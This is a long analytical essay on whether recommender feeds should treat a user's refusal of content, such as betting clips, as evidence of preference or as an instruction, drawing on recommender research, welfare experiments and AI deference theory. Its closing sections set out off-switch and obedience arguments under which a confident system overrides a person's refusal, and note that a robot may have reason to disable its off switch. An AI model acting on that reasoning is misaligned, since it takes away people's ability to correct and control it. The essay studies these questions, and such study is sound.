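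Counting the views as one is also crude, and a slightly more realistic model gives a stranger answer. Suppose the user finishes 70% of clips on topics they want and 50% of clips on topics they don't, a ratio of 1.4. On one evening in five, they watch without deciding and finish every clip, whatever the topic. On the other evenings they decide clip by clip, and to keep the same averages they must finish 62.5% of wanted clips and 37.5% of unwanted ones.

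Even for a topic the user loves, the chance of finishing ten clips in a row on an ordinary evening is only about 0.9%. An unbroken run of ten therefore nearly always means autopilot, which is equally likely whether or not the user wants the topic. In this model, the whole run is weaker evidence than a single finished clip. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.04, which raises the probability that the user wants the topic from 4.8% to 4.9%.

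If the user had finished seven clips and skipped three, the probability would be 28%, because the skips show that the user was choosing. A weighted sum that gives viewing a positive weight would wrongly treat the unbroken run as the stronger sign of interest.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a system should look for views that don't all share one explanation. Ten views on ten different days, at different hours and with autoplay off, would come much closer to justifying the 59%. Views on ten late nights might not, because tiredness could explain them all.

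The same mistake can make a refusal count for too much. The betting user pressed "Not interested" on several clips on Sunday. If the system counted three presses as independent, they would be worth 8,000 to 1, and it would take 27 views to outweigh them. Three presses in a minute probably express one decision. Even with a correct probability, the platform's choice of what to show also depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

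### Using refusals to work out what views mean

The example assumed the ratios of 1.4 and 20. A platform would have to estimate them, but its logs don't record which clips people wanted. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, found a way to make such estimates on Twitter by assuming that one signal is trustworthy and using it to interpret the others.

Researchers studied notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to recommend tweets, using three days of data from millions of users. People could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody pressed it on a notification they valued. They call such a signal an anchor.

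A simplified example shows how the anchor works. Suppose that people press "See less often" on 1% of notifications and that half of all notifications are unvalued. Since every press falls on an unvalued notification, people must press on 2% of the unvalued ones. If they pressed on 0.1% of the notifications they replied to, about 5% of those were unvalued (0.1 ÷ 2), so a notification that got a reply had a 95% chance of being valued. If they pressed on 0.6% of the notifications they opened, 30% of those were unvalued. The platform can make the same estimate for any behaviour or combination of behaviours without asking anyone what they valued.

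The method requires three conditions. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user did. It must come last, so that no other behaviour depends on it. Some behaviours may make a press more likely, but a press must mean the same thing after any of them.

The real calculation was harder because people usually look at a notification before rejecting it. Those who had opened one were more likely to press "See less often", probably because they now knew what it was. Milli and colleagues compared three models: one that treated all behaviours as independent given value, one that left out this habit of looking first, and one that included it. The table shows each model's probability that a user valued a notification, given their behaviour.

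| Behaviour | All behaviours independent | Ignoring that people look first | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watching the video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Replying | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Marking as a favourite | 58% | 67% | 95% |
| Lingering for over 20 seconds | 2% | 30% | 99% |

The independent model, which makes the same assumption as the 59% calculation, fails completely. Most of its estimates were negative probabilities, which the researchers set to zero. The second model treats the extra presses after opening as a sign that people dislike what they open. Adding that connection changes lingering from fairly strong evidence against value to almost conclusive evidence for it.

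Nobody checked these figures against what users wanted. Milli and colleagues judged the full model by whether its results looked sensible, for example whether a favourite counted for more than a click. They also had to estimate how people behave towards notifications they value. To do this, they compared notifications sent at random with ones the algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. The 99% figure for lingering warrants caution because people also linger over posts that anger them, and the method can detect this only if they then press the button.

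Mistaken presses also cause errors. Suppose people press on 2% of unvalued notifications and, by accident, on 0.1% of valued ones. If 5% of the notifications that get replies are unvalued, the press rate among them is about 0.2%, and a model that ignores mistakes would put the unvalued share at about 10%. The error is proportionally largest for the behaviours that show most value, because almost all the presses that follow them are accidents. If the designers know how often a press is a mistake, they can build this into the anchor. Mistakes that are more common after some behaviours than others break the third condition and are harder to correct for.

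A user may also deliberately press "See less often" on a good notification because the account sends too many. People who never press such a button, who were 71% of users on Kuaishou, distort the results in the other direction, because whatever they typically do will look like a sign of value.

The ratio of 20 could also come from a press rate of 2% on unwanted items and 0.1% on wanted ones. Milli assumes no mistakes, which makes the ratio infinite, so no amount of viewing could outweigh a press. That assumption does little harm when the press concerns one notification that the user will never see again. It would be far too strong for a whole topic, because a person can reject one betting clip and like the next.

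### Ratings and return visits

Another approach is to assume that people's choices and their later ratings depend on the same two values, but to different degrees. *Recommendation and Temptation* gives every item an enrichment value, which is what the user gets out of it, and a temptation value, which is its pull in the moment. The model assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, since rating takes more thought.

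With two equations and two unknowns, the system can solve for both values. Suppose enrichment makes up 30% of the choice and 80% of the rating, and a betting clip scores 7 as a choice and 2 as a rating. Then its temptation is 10 and its enrichment is 0. (The choice score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the rating is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.)

If we swap the percentages, so that enrichment counts for 80% of the choice and 30% of the rating, the same 7 and 2 give an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of −1, which makes the clip excellent for the user. The conclusion depends on assuming that people are more thoughtful when they rate than when they choose. That is usually reasonable, but a hasty "Not interested" in a fiddly menu might be an exception.

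In tests on simulated data and film ratings, a recommender built on this model did better than ones that ignored temptation. The model also accounts for what people would do instead. Removing the clips helps if the betting user would otherwise read a book, but it may not if they would open a betting app. In that case, a moderately tempting football clip might be the best thing to show.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for evidence in when people come back. They work at Meta, and their idea is that a worthwhile session makes a person more likely to return for a long time, while a merely moreish one has an effect that soon fades. They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

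visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the user's background rate of visiting, and the sum runs over all earlier visits, with s the number of days since each one. The α₁ term is the impulsive effect of that visit, and the α₂ term is the effect of its real value. Their sizes depend on what the user saw. The β terms set how fast each effect fades, and the model assumes that the impulsive one fades faster. In most of the simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one day an impulsive effect would be down to 2% of its initial strength and the effect of value to 37%.

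Agarwal and colleagues proved that enough data on visits can separate the two effects if they fade at different rates, the sessions cover a wide enough variety of content, and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. The last condition is hard to meet because most feeds react to previous visits.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. It recovered their preferences well, and when value and moreishness differed even slightly, recommending by engagement achieved only about half the possible value. But one experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten sessions a day. They suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, though this could group someone who has sworn off gambling with someone who enjoys it.

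When the two effects faded at the same rate, the method could no longer distinguish them. This is a serious limitation for the betting user, because someone who comes back every day to win back losses would look like someone who gets lasting value from the clips. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Their method also doesn't use refusals, which would be the most informative data in this case.

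Two later papers cite this work but take different directions. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is about letting people control recommenders in natural language, so it relies on what users say. *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026) applies the distinction between fast and slow thinking to the recommender itself.

### Asking whether a learned preference is welcome

These methods all look for a want that existed before the system measured it, but the feed may have helped to create that want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure this influence in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a given recommender, then compare that change with the "natural shift" that would occur under random recommendations. In their simulations, a recommender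 that maximised long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

For the betting user, the system would compare a week of the usual feed with a week of random clips. If the user shows interest in betting only with the usual feed, Tuesday's views partly reflect the feed's influence, and the system shouldn't count them as independent evidence against the refusal.

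Ashton and Franklin object that a shift caused by the recommender can be welcome. Some people are glad that a recommender got them interested in something, and an analysis of causes can't distinguish them from people who resent it. The system also needs information about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes they didn't. A person can also like something and be glad they do, dislike it and be glad they do, or dislike it and wish they liked it, as many people do with exercise.

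They propose showing people what the system has learned and asking whether it is right. If someone's viewing suggests a taste for 1970s musicals but the person says it doesn't reflect their broader tastes, the system treats the viewing as an anomaly. With the betting user, the system would ask directly about the topic instead of guessing about the ten views, and one answer could settle whether those views should count.

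Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences can change but are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. Even if a choice about one's choices has no special authority, as Bernheim and Rangel hold, a system can reasonably rely for longer on an answer that rarely changes. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could start changing people's meta-preferences too, and they haven't tested how easy that would be.

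### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he might hold the one hand that beats it. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite wishes. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the better cards.

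Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this example to illustrate a general problem. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and lapse. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. The betting user's record therefore fits all of these accounts:

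| What the user wants | How well the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| No betting clips on Sunday, and betting clips on Tuesday night | Perfectly |
| The exact opposite | As badly as possible, always choosing the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Not applicable, since the user acts from fixed habit |
| A feed without betting clips | Well on Sunday, badly when tired |

More data won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, makes the problem worse here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The first three accounts need little more than a list of what the user does. The fourth is longer because it also has to specify when tiredness matters and how much. They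 argue, but don't prove, that sensible accounts are always more complicated. They do prove that reversing both the wants and the planner barely changes the length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

People guess each other's wishes fairly well and tend to agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which they didn't get from observation alone. A learning system needs such assumptions too. Kleinberg assumes that the deliberate system's preferences are what the user really wants. *Recommendation and Temptation* assumes that people think more carefully when they rate things than when they choose them. Agarwal assumes that value affects behavior for longer than impulse does.

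Pressing a button to refuse something is also behaviour, so a refusal can't fill the gap by itself. The second account in the table can explain it as the act of a user who loves betting clips and perversely refuses them. A refusal counts for more than a view only if the designers assume that people who refuse something generally mean it. This mild assumption, which people make about each other all the time, rules out the second and third accounts.

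It doesn't rule out the first account, because a user who doesn't want betting clips on Sunday but does want them on Tuesday was still sincere on Sunday. To choose between the first account and the fourth, the designers must also assume that a refusal applies to later occasions. They have good reason to assume this, because the clip was already on the screen when the user pressed the button, so the press could only affect what came afterwards. Someone who cared only about that moment could have swiped. But this assumption doesn't settle how long the refusal lasts or how much else it covers.

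Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's judgments of themselves can supply what is missing, because these judgments vary with culture, personal history and even the order of the questions. A differently worded menu might have produced a different refusal. This variation is a reason to give a refusal a finite weight, such as the ratio of 20, instead of treating it as infallible. But it gives little reason to favor viewing over the refusal, since viewing varies with circumstances at least as much and the user wasn't trying to tell the platform anything by it.

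A platform could try to check the ratio by asking a sample of people, when they are calm, whether they meant their refusals and still stand by them. This would be worth doing because it would catch accidental presses and misunderstood menus. But the answers would also be behaviour that the platform has to interpret, and it could learn from them only by assuming that people answer such questions sincerely.

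## Are people better off when their stated wishes are followed?

To find out whether people mean what they say they want, researchers have given it to them, or simulated doing so, with phone apps, news articles and social media feeds, and looked at how they fared. Like platforms, researchers can't directly observe how well off someone is, so each experiment relies on a stand-in, such as a survey answer, the price a person would pay, or what the person chooses later. On most of these measures, people do better when they get what they asked for, but they don't always enjoy it more.

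### Limits that people set on their own phones

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied how long people use apps rather than what they see there. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app to record their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting.

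A randomly chosen group could set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and people who reached a limit usually couldn't override it immediately. The researchers didn't pay anyone to set limits, but 78% of the group set ones that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

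Several measures serve as proxies for welfare here. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits, or about 55 cents per hour of use avoided. They also scored lower on an index of smartphone addiction and said their screen time was closer to their ideal.

The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. These participants reported better concentration and less distraction, but the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

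If betting clips are habit-forming in the same way, a user might be less interested in betting after a platform honoured their refusal for a month.

From the two results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because their model also counts the habit that each day's extra use builds. They define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance. Treating the 31% as a loss therefore means favoring the advance choice over the one made in the moment, which Bernheim and Rangel would not do automatically.

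The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers who had answered an advert. Its surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had a smaller effect without this guidance, so platforms that leave users to find the controls in a menu may see less benefit.

### Articles people would ideally read

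In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles. Each was then recommended one of ten other articles, chosen by their predicted actual preferences, by their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the models of actual and ideal preferences would have picked different articles. For example, the ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference models were more likely to recommend an article about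 a paternity scandal. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including people who would have preferred a random one.

| Outcome (on a 7-point scale unless marked) | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
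| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Someone who thinks enjoyment is what matters could cite this experiment in favour of following behaviour, because people clicked more on the articles they actually wanted and enjoyed them more, though they didn't think those articles did them as much good.

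That judgment may not be independent of the wish it is supposed to test. Someone who believes they ought to read about personal finance will probably say that they would ideally like to and, afterwards, that it left them better off. This objection applies less to willingness to pay, but participants only named a price, and the difference was 35 cents a month.

The comparison was also an easier test for ideal preferences than the betting user's case would be. In the training data, the article chosen for ideal preferences scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the alternative on the ideal scale and only about 4 points lower on the actual scale, so readers gave up little of what they actually wanted. Someone who finds betting clips very hard to resist would give up more, at least in the short run. Reading one article also can't show how a person would feel after a month of such recommendations.

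### Ranking Twitter by what users asked for

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) has the same lead author as the study of "See less often" presses, but it surveys Twitter users directly. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Users said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it made them feel and, if it was political, how it affected their view of the other side.

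Overall, users wanted the engagement ranking's tweets only very slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its selection contained considerably more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17). It also made them feel slightly happier, as the researchers had expected, but they had not expected it to make readers angrier, sadder and more anxious too. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the newest tweets first.

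The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness.

However, ranking by stated preferences reduced hostility unevenly. A Democrat would see fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans as before. The new timeline removed much of what users disliked, but its effect on how they felt about either side did not differ significantly from the old timeline's. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that people may favour their own political side partly out of deliberate preference, which asking them what they want wouldn't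 correct.

The third timeline broke ties between equally wanted tweets at random. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. A platform could do the same to limit a side effect on other people while still giving each user tweets they had said they wanted.

Nobody used the third timeline. It necessarily scores well on what users say they want, because the researchers built it from those answers. The reported emotions are a better test, but they are reactions to single tweets in a survey. The researchers also had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement, so the experiment can't show what Twitter could have offered by searching all its tweets. For example, a user might welcome civil posts from political opponents but have had none in the sample.

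### Stated values and angry replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the X feeds of 715 American users with what those users care about in general. In September and October 2024, participants completed a survey covering 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then measured which posts X was more likely to promote into the "For You" feed, among those from accounts the participants followed.

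They compared the resulting rankings of values using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The posts from accounts people followed matched their own values moderately well, at 0.30. What X promoted from among those posts ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans:

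| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study, the figure for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

People's likes and reposts fit their stated values quite well, but their replies don't, probably because people often reply in order to argue. X weights replies far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that X learns from these replies to show them more such posts. They didn't test this causally, and they had little data on replies. Their sample had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies if replies made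 up 6.8% of the sample, as they did of engagement generally.

Better support for the explanation came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him saying that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, or posts that provoke anger. He said X had since multiplied the influence of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The feed Epstein's team measured in 2024 was therefore quite different from the one X ran two years later.

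This experiment uses a weaker proxy for welfare than the others because the researchers measured agreement with a survey of values, not whether anyone felt better or worse. A person who values tolerance might still want to read intolerant posts so they can answer them. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed matched entirely to people's values could become an echo chamber, which he called "a very scary and dark reality".

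Several of the same researchers have built such a feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), users of X set sliders for the values they wanted to see, and the system reordered their feeds accordingly. The new order had almost no relation to X's own. Participants could recognise the reordered feed 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several. This shows that people could notice the sliders' effect, but it isn't evidence that they benefited from it.

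### Changing what people see for weeks

The strongest field evidence about content comes from a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026, *Frictions in News Consumption*). Participants reported how partisan and how reliable they wanted the news pages they followed to be. On average, the pages they actually followed were more partisan and less reliable than they wanted.

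Some participants then saw a menu that let them follow popular news pages or unfollow their current ones with one click. Without any new information or payment, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. Another group received information about the reliability of news pages but no menu, and the information had no detectable effect on which pages they followed.

The menu moved people's choices closer to what they had said they wanted. The changes were still in place four weeks later, and participants who had used the menu, with or without added information, reported being more trusting of the news they saw on Facebook and more satisfied with it. Among those whose browsing the researchers could track, following a page through the menu more than doubled the chance of visiting it over the next month. The proxies for being better off therefore include how close people's choices came to their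 stated ideal, whether they kept those choices, and how they answered a later survey.

People may pick respectable newspapers because a researcher is watching. To test this, before one group made their choices, the team had them withdraw its permission to see which pages they followed. The team asked for the data only weeks later. The results were similar to those of a group that received the same menu and information while being observed.

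In their experiment, Braghieri and colleagues also found that participants had mostly come to follow news pages passively, through suggestions from friends and from Facebook. This casts doubt on how Milli's and Epstein's teams both treat the accounts people follow, as evidence of their considered choices. A platform that compares a refusal with the user's follows might therefore be comparing it with accounts the user hardly chose.

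Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, comes closer to testing refusals. It lets people name subjects they want to "See More" of or "Avoid", prompts them to refine these wishes as they watch, and adds or removes videos to match. It also simulates viewing in the background to steer YouTube's own recommendations. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the extension over ten days with a version that acted only when the user took the initiative.

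Videos that people wanted made up 49% of the feed with the full version and 20% with the other. These videos' share of viewing time rose from 21% to 59%, so people mostly watched what they had asked for once it was in the feed. People with the full version revised their wishes 11.5 times on average, while hardly anyone with the other version revised theirs.

The experiment had only 15 participants. Both groups could state their wishes, so it tested whether frequent prompts and automatic adjustment help, not whether following wishes is better than following behaviour. Barua and colleagues measured how well the feed matched what people wanted, and participants described browsing more purposefully, but this does not show that their lives improved.

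Much larger experiments have had other aims. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five algorithms that reordered posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people who kept its extension for at least a week. The algorithms were meant to reduce polarization rather than give each user what they had asked for.

### How stated wishes go wrong

When asked what they want, people tend to describe the person they would like to be. Khambatta's participants enjoyed the articles they ideally wanted less than the ones they actually wanted. A platform that always took people's stated ideals literally could recommend many articles that users consider worthwhile but don't open. An aspiration can still be a good guide, but people may not always want to act on it.

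A stated wish may also concern other people. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished the posts that tend to draw engagement from those an ideal feed should prioritise. Their answers partly reflected concern about what others should see. Someone who says a feed should carry fewer betting clips may be thinking of teenagers and still be happy to watch the clips.

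Lists of interests also leave a lot out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* found that news readers' declared interests usually included the category they clicked most, but that their whole list overlapped much less with their three most-clicked categories. It measured overlap by dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. A reader who declares politics, business and sport but mostly clicks on politics, crime and weather would score one in five, or 0.2.

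The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 when the researchers shuffled the lists among readers. Sparse records lowered the average, since readers with at least ten clicks averaged 0.31. The app's layout may also have lowered it. About 65% of clicks came through the headline sections, so a reader might open a crime story because it was the main news that day. Still, a platform that recommended only declared interests would miss much of what these people read.

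By contrast, people seem to predict their own behaviour fairly well. Participants in Allcott's control group underestimated their future use of the six apps by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%, although the researchers had reminded them of their recent use. Someone who refuses betting clips because they expect to watch too many may well be right about that.

Willingness to pay is also a flawed measure of welfare. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first learned what participants preferred, then offered them a costly choice between two algorithms. When the better algorithm was worth an extra dollar to them, they were willing to pay only about 15 cents more for it. If people undervalue recommendations this much outside the laboratory, a small willingness to pay is poor evidence that the benefit is small, and people may not bother to use a control that would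 help them.

Even a platform that trusted what people say would have few answers to work with. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, but only on about 0.5% of views, to avoid interrupting them too often.

### From general wishes to one refusal

Most of these experiments tested broad wishes about time, values or kinds of news, so they bear only indirectly on the betting user. Allcott's limits come closest in form, because people decided in advance to restrict a particular temptation and the restriction then held. But they limited how long people could use an app, not what they saw there. Unfollowing a page through Braghieri's menu is a specific refusal, but the results combine it with following new pages. Compass similarly reports the effect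 of its "Avoid" requests less fully than the share of videos people wanted.

Some of the errors people make when stating their wishes probably matter less for a refusal. The user who refuses betting clips only has to be right about one dislike, which is easier than listing everything they like. They are usually reacting to a clip on the screen rather than answering an abstract question about their ideal feed, and they have no researcher to impress. A refusal can still be aspirational, since someone may press the button because they think they should have outgrown betting.

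A refusal is also less reliable than the wishes in these experiments. Allcott's participants worked out their ideal screen time before setting limits, and Braghieri's looked through a menu of alternatives. A person who presses "Not interested" may spend only a second deciding and may misunderstand what the button does. Evidence that people benefit when their considered wishes are followed therefore supports following a refusal that the user has thought about, or later confirms, more than following a single hasty press.

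Researchers could test this directly with people who had refused a subject. They would randomly assign each person to have the platform either honour the refusal fully or let viewing outweigh it. After a few weeks, they could ask how satisfied each group was and let everyone choose between the two arrangements.

Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, have registered a laboratory experiment that would come closer to such a test. In an earlier field experiment, they found that algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies as they are. They now plan to ask participants which kinds of content they want, randomly assign them to short simulated feeds, and compare what they watch with what they said they wanted, to measure the harm or benefit.

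## Is a refusal evidence about a preference or an instruction to obey?

Suppose a platform's unusually good preference model estimates a 95% chance that the user would be happier with the betting clips, even after taking Sunday's refusal into account. The user has never gambled, enjoys arguing about odds, and probably pressed the button in a bad mood. Should the platform still keep the clips out?

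Whether a refusal is evidence or an instruction depends on why refusals matter. A refusal may matter as evidence, because people usually know what they want better than a platform does. If that is the only reason, the platform should still show clips the user has refused when it is confident that the refusal is a mistake. But the user may also have the authority to decide what goes in the feed, in which case the refusal is an instruction that holds even when it is a mistake. The two reasons usually lead to the same action, but they lead to different ones when the system is confident that the refusal is mistaken, which will happen more often as models improve.

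In his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates several reasons for wanting a choice. Choice has "predictive" value when it tends to get him what he likes, as ordering from a menu usually does. It loses that value if he is drunk, or if his more sophisticated friends would order better. Choice has "demonstrative" value when the result should express something about the chooser, which is why he wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, though she would pick one she liked more. Choice has "symbolic" value when losing it would imply that he wasn't competent to choose.

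A better preference model makes a refusal less useful for predicting what a user will enjoy, but it doesn't weaken the other reasons to respect the refusal. A user who doesn't want to be a person who watches betting clips still loses something if the platform overrules them, even if they end up enjoying the clips. The loss is probably small for most presses of "Not interested", which express much less than choosing an anniversary present does.

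### When it pays to defer

A well-known formal argument for deference treats a refusal entirely as evidence about what the person prefers. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person allow or stop it. They prove that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by letting them decide, because they stop it only when the action would have been bad.

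Real people make mistakes. Suppose that showing the user betting clips is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, and that leaving them out is worth 0. If the platform shows them without asking, the expected value is:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If it asks first and the user always answers correctly, the value is 0.8. Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. The platform then shows welcome clips with probability 1 − e and unwelcome ones with probability e, so asking is worth:

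0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.8 − 1.2e

This is more than 0.4 whenever e is below one third. A platform that is 80% sure the user would welcome the clips should therefore still defer to someone who is wrong three times in ten. With the same payoffs, that tolerance shrinks quickly as the platform becomes more confident:

| Platform's confidence that the clips are welcome | Value of showing them without asking | Deferring is better if the user's error rate is below |
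|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 2% |

Above this threshold, a refusal also no longer changes what the platform does. At an error rate of one third, a "no" lowers the chance that the clips are welcome from 80% to 67%, where the expected value of showing them is exactly zero. If the user errs more often than that, showing the clips still has positive expected value after a "no", and the platform gains nothing by asking. So the robot in this model never obeys a refusal that leaves the expected value of acting positive.

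Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference has limits. They say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their result to any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers could make a machine more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the machine can provide, and lowers it more when the machine has many options, as a feed does when it chooses among thousands of items.

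Their model also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information. They warn that if the robot can learn in other ways, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself. A feed does have another way to learn, since it can become more confident about the user's preferences by showing betting clips the user asked not to see and recording whether the user watches.

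### When a system that infers beats one that obeys

Smitha Milli, who later led the Twitter studies, asked whether a machine should follow orders if it can work out what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on that estimate. The person gives a new order each round and sometimes makes mistakes, but rarely serious ones.

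"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that infers a person's preferences as well as possible does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that obeying every order is best only if the person never errs. Any one order may be a mistake, but mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders, so the robot can learn what the person wants. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when that order is the best option. A person who makes more mistakes is harder to learn from, but the robot eventually gains more by disobeying them.

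This proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what sorts of things the person might care about. In simulations, robots whose models left some of these out obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included things the person didn't care about obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that simply obeyed.

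A betting feed could easily use a model that describes clips only by sport, presenter, humour and length. This is dangerous because the model can't represent that a user is trying to stop gambling. It may treat the first refusal of a funny football clip as a mistake, because everything it measures suggests that the user would like the clip. After more refusals, it may lower its estimate of the user's interest in football.

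Such a robot's model cannot account for some orders, however much the robot has learned. Milli and colleagues give the example of three options that score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. The robot adds up the features with a fixed weight on each, so the middle option can never score higher than both the others. If the options are feeds with no betting clips, a few, or many, a user who asks for a few will get none or many.

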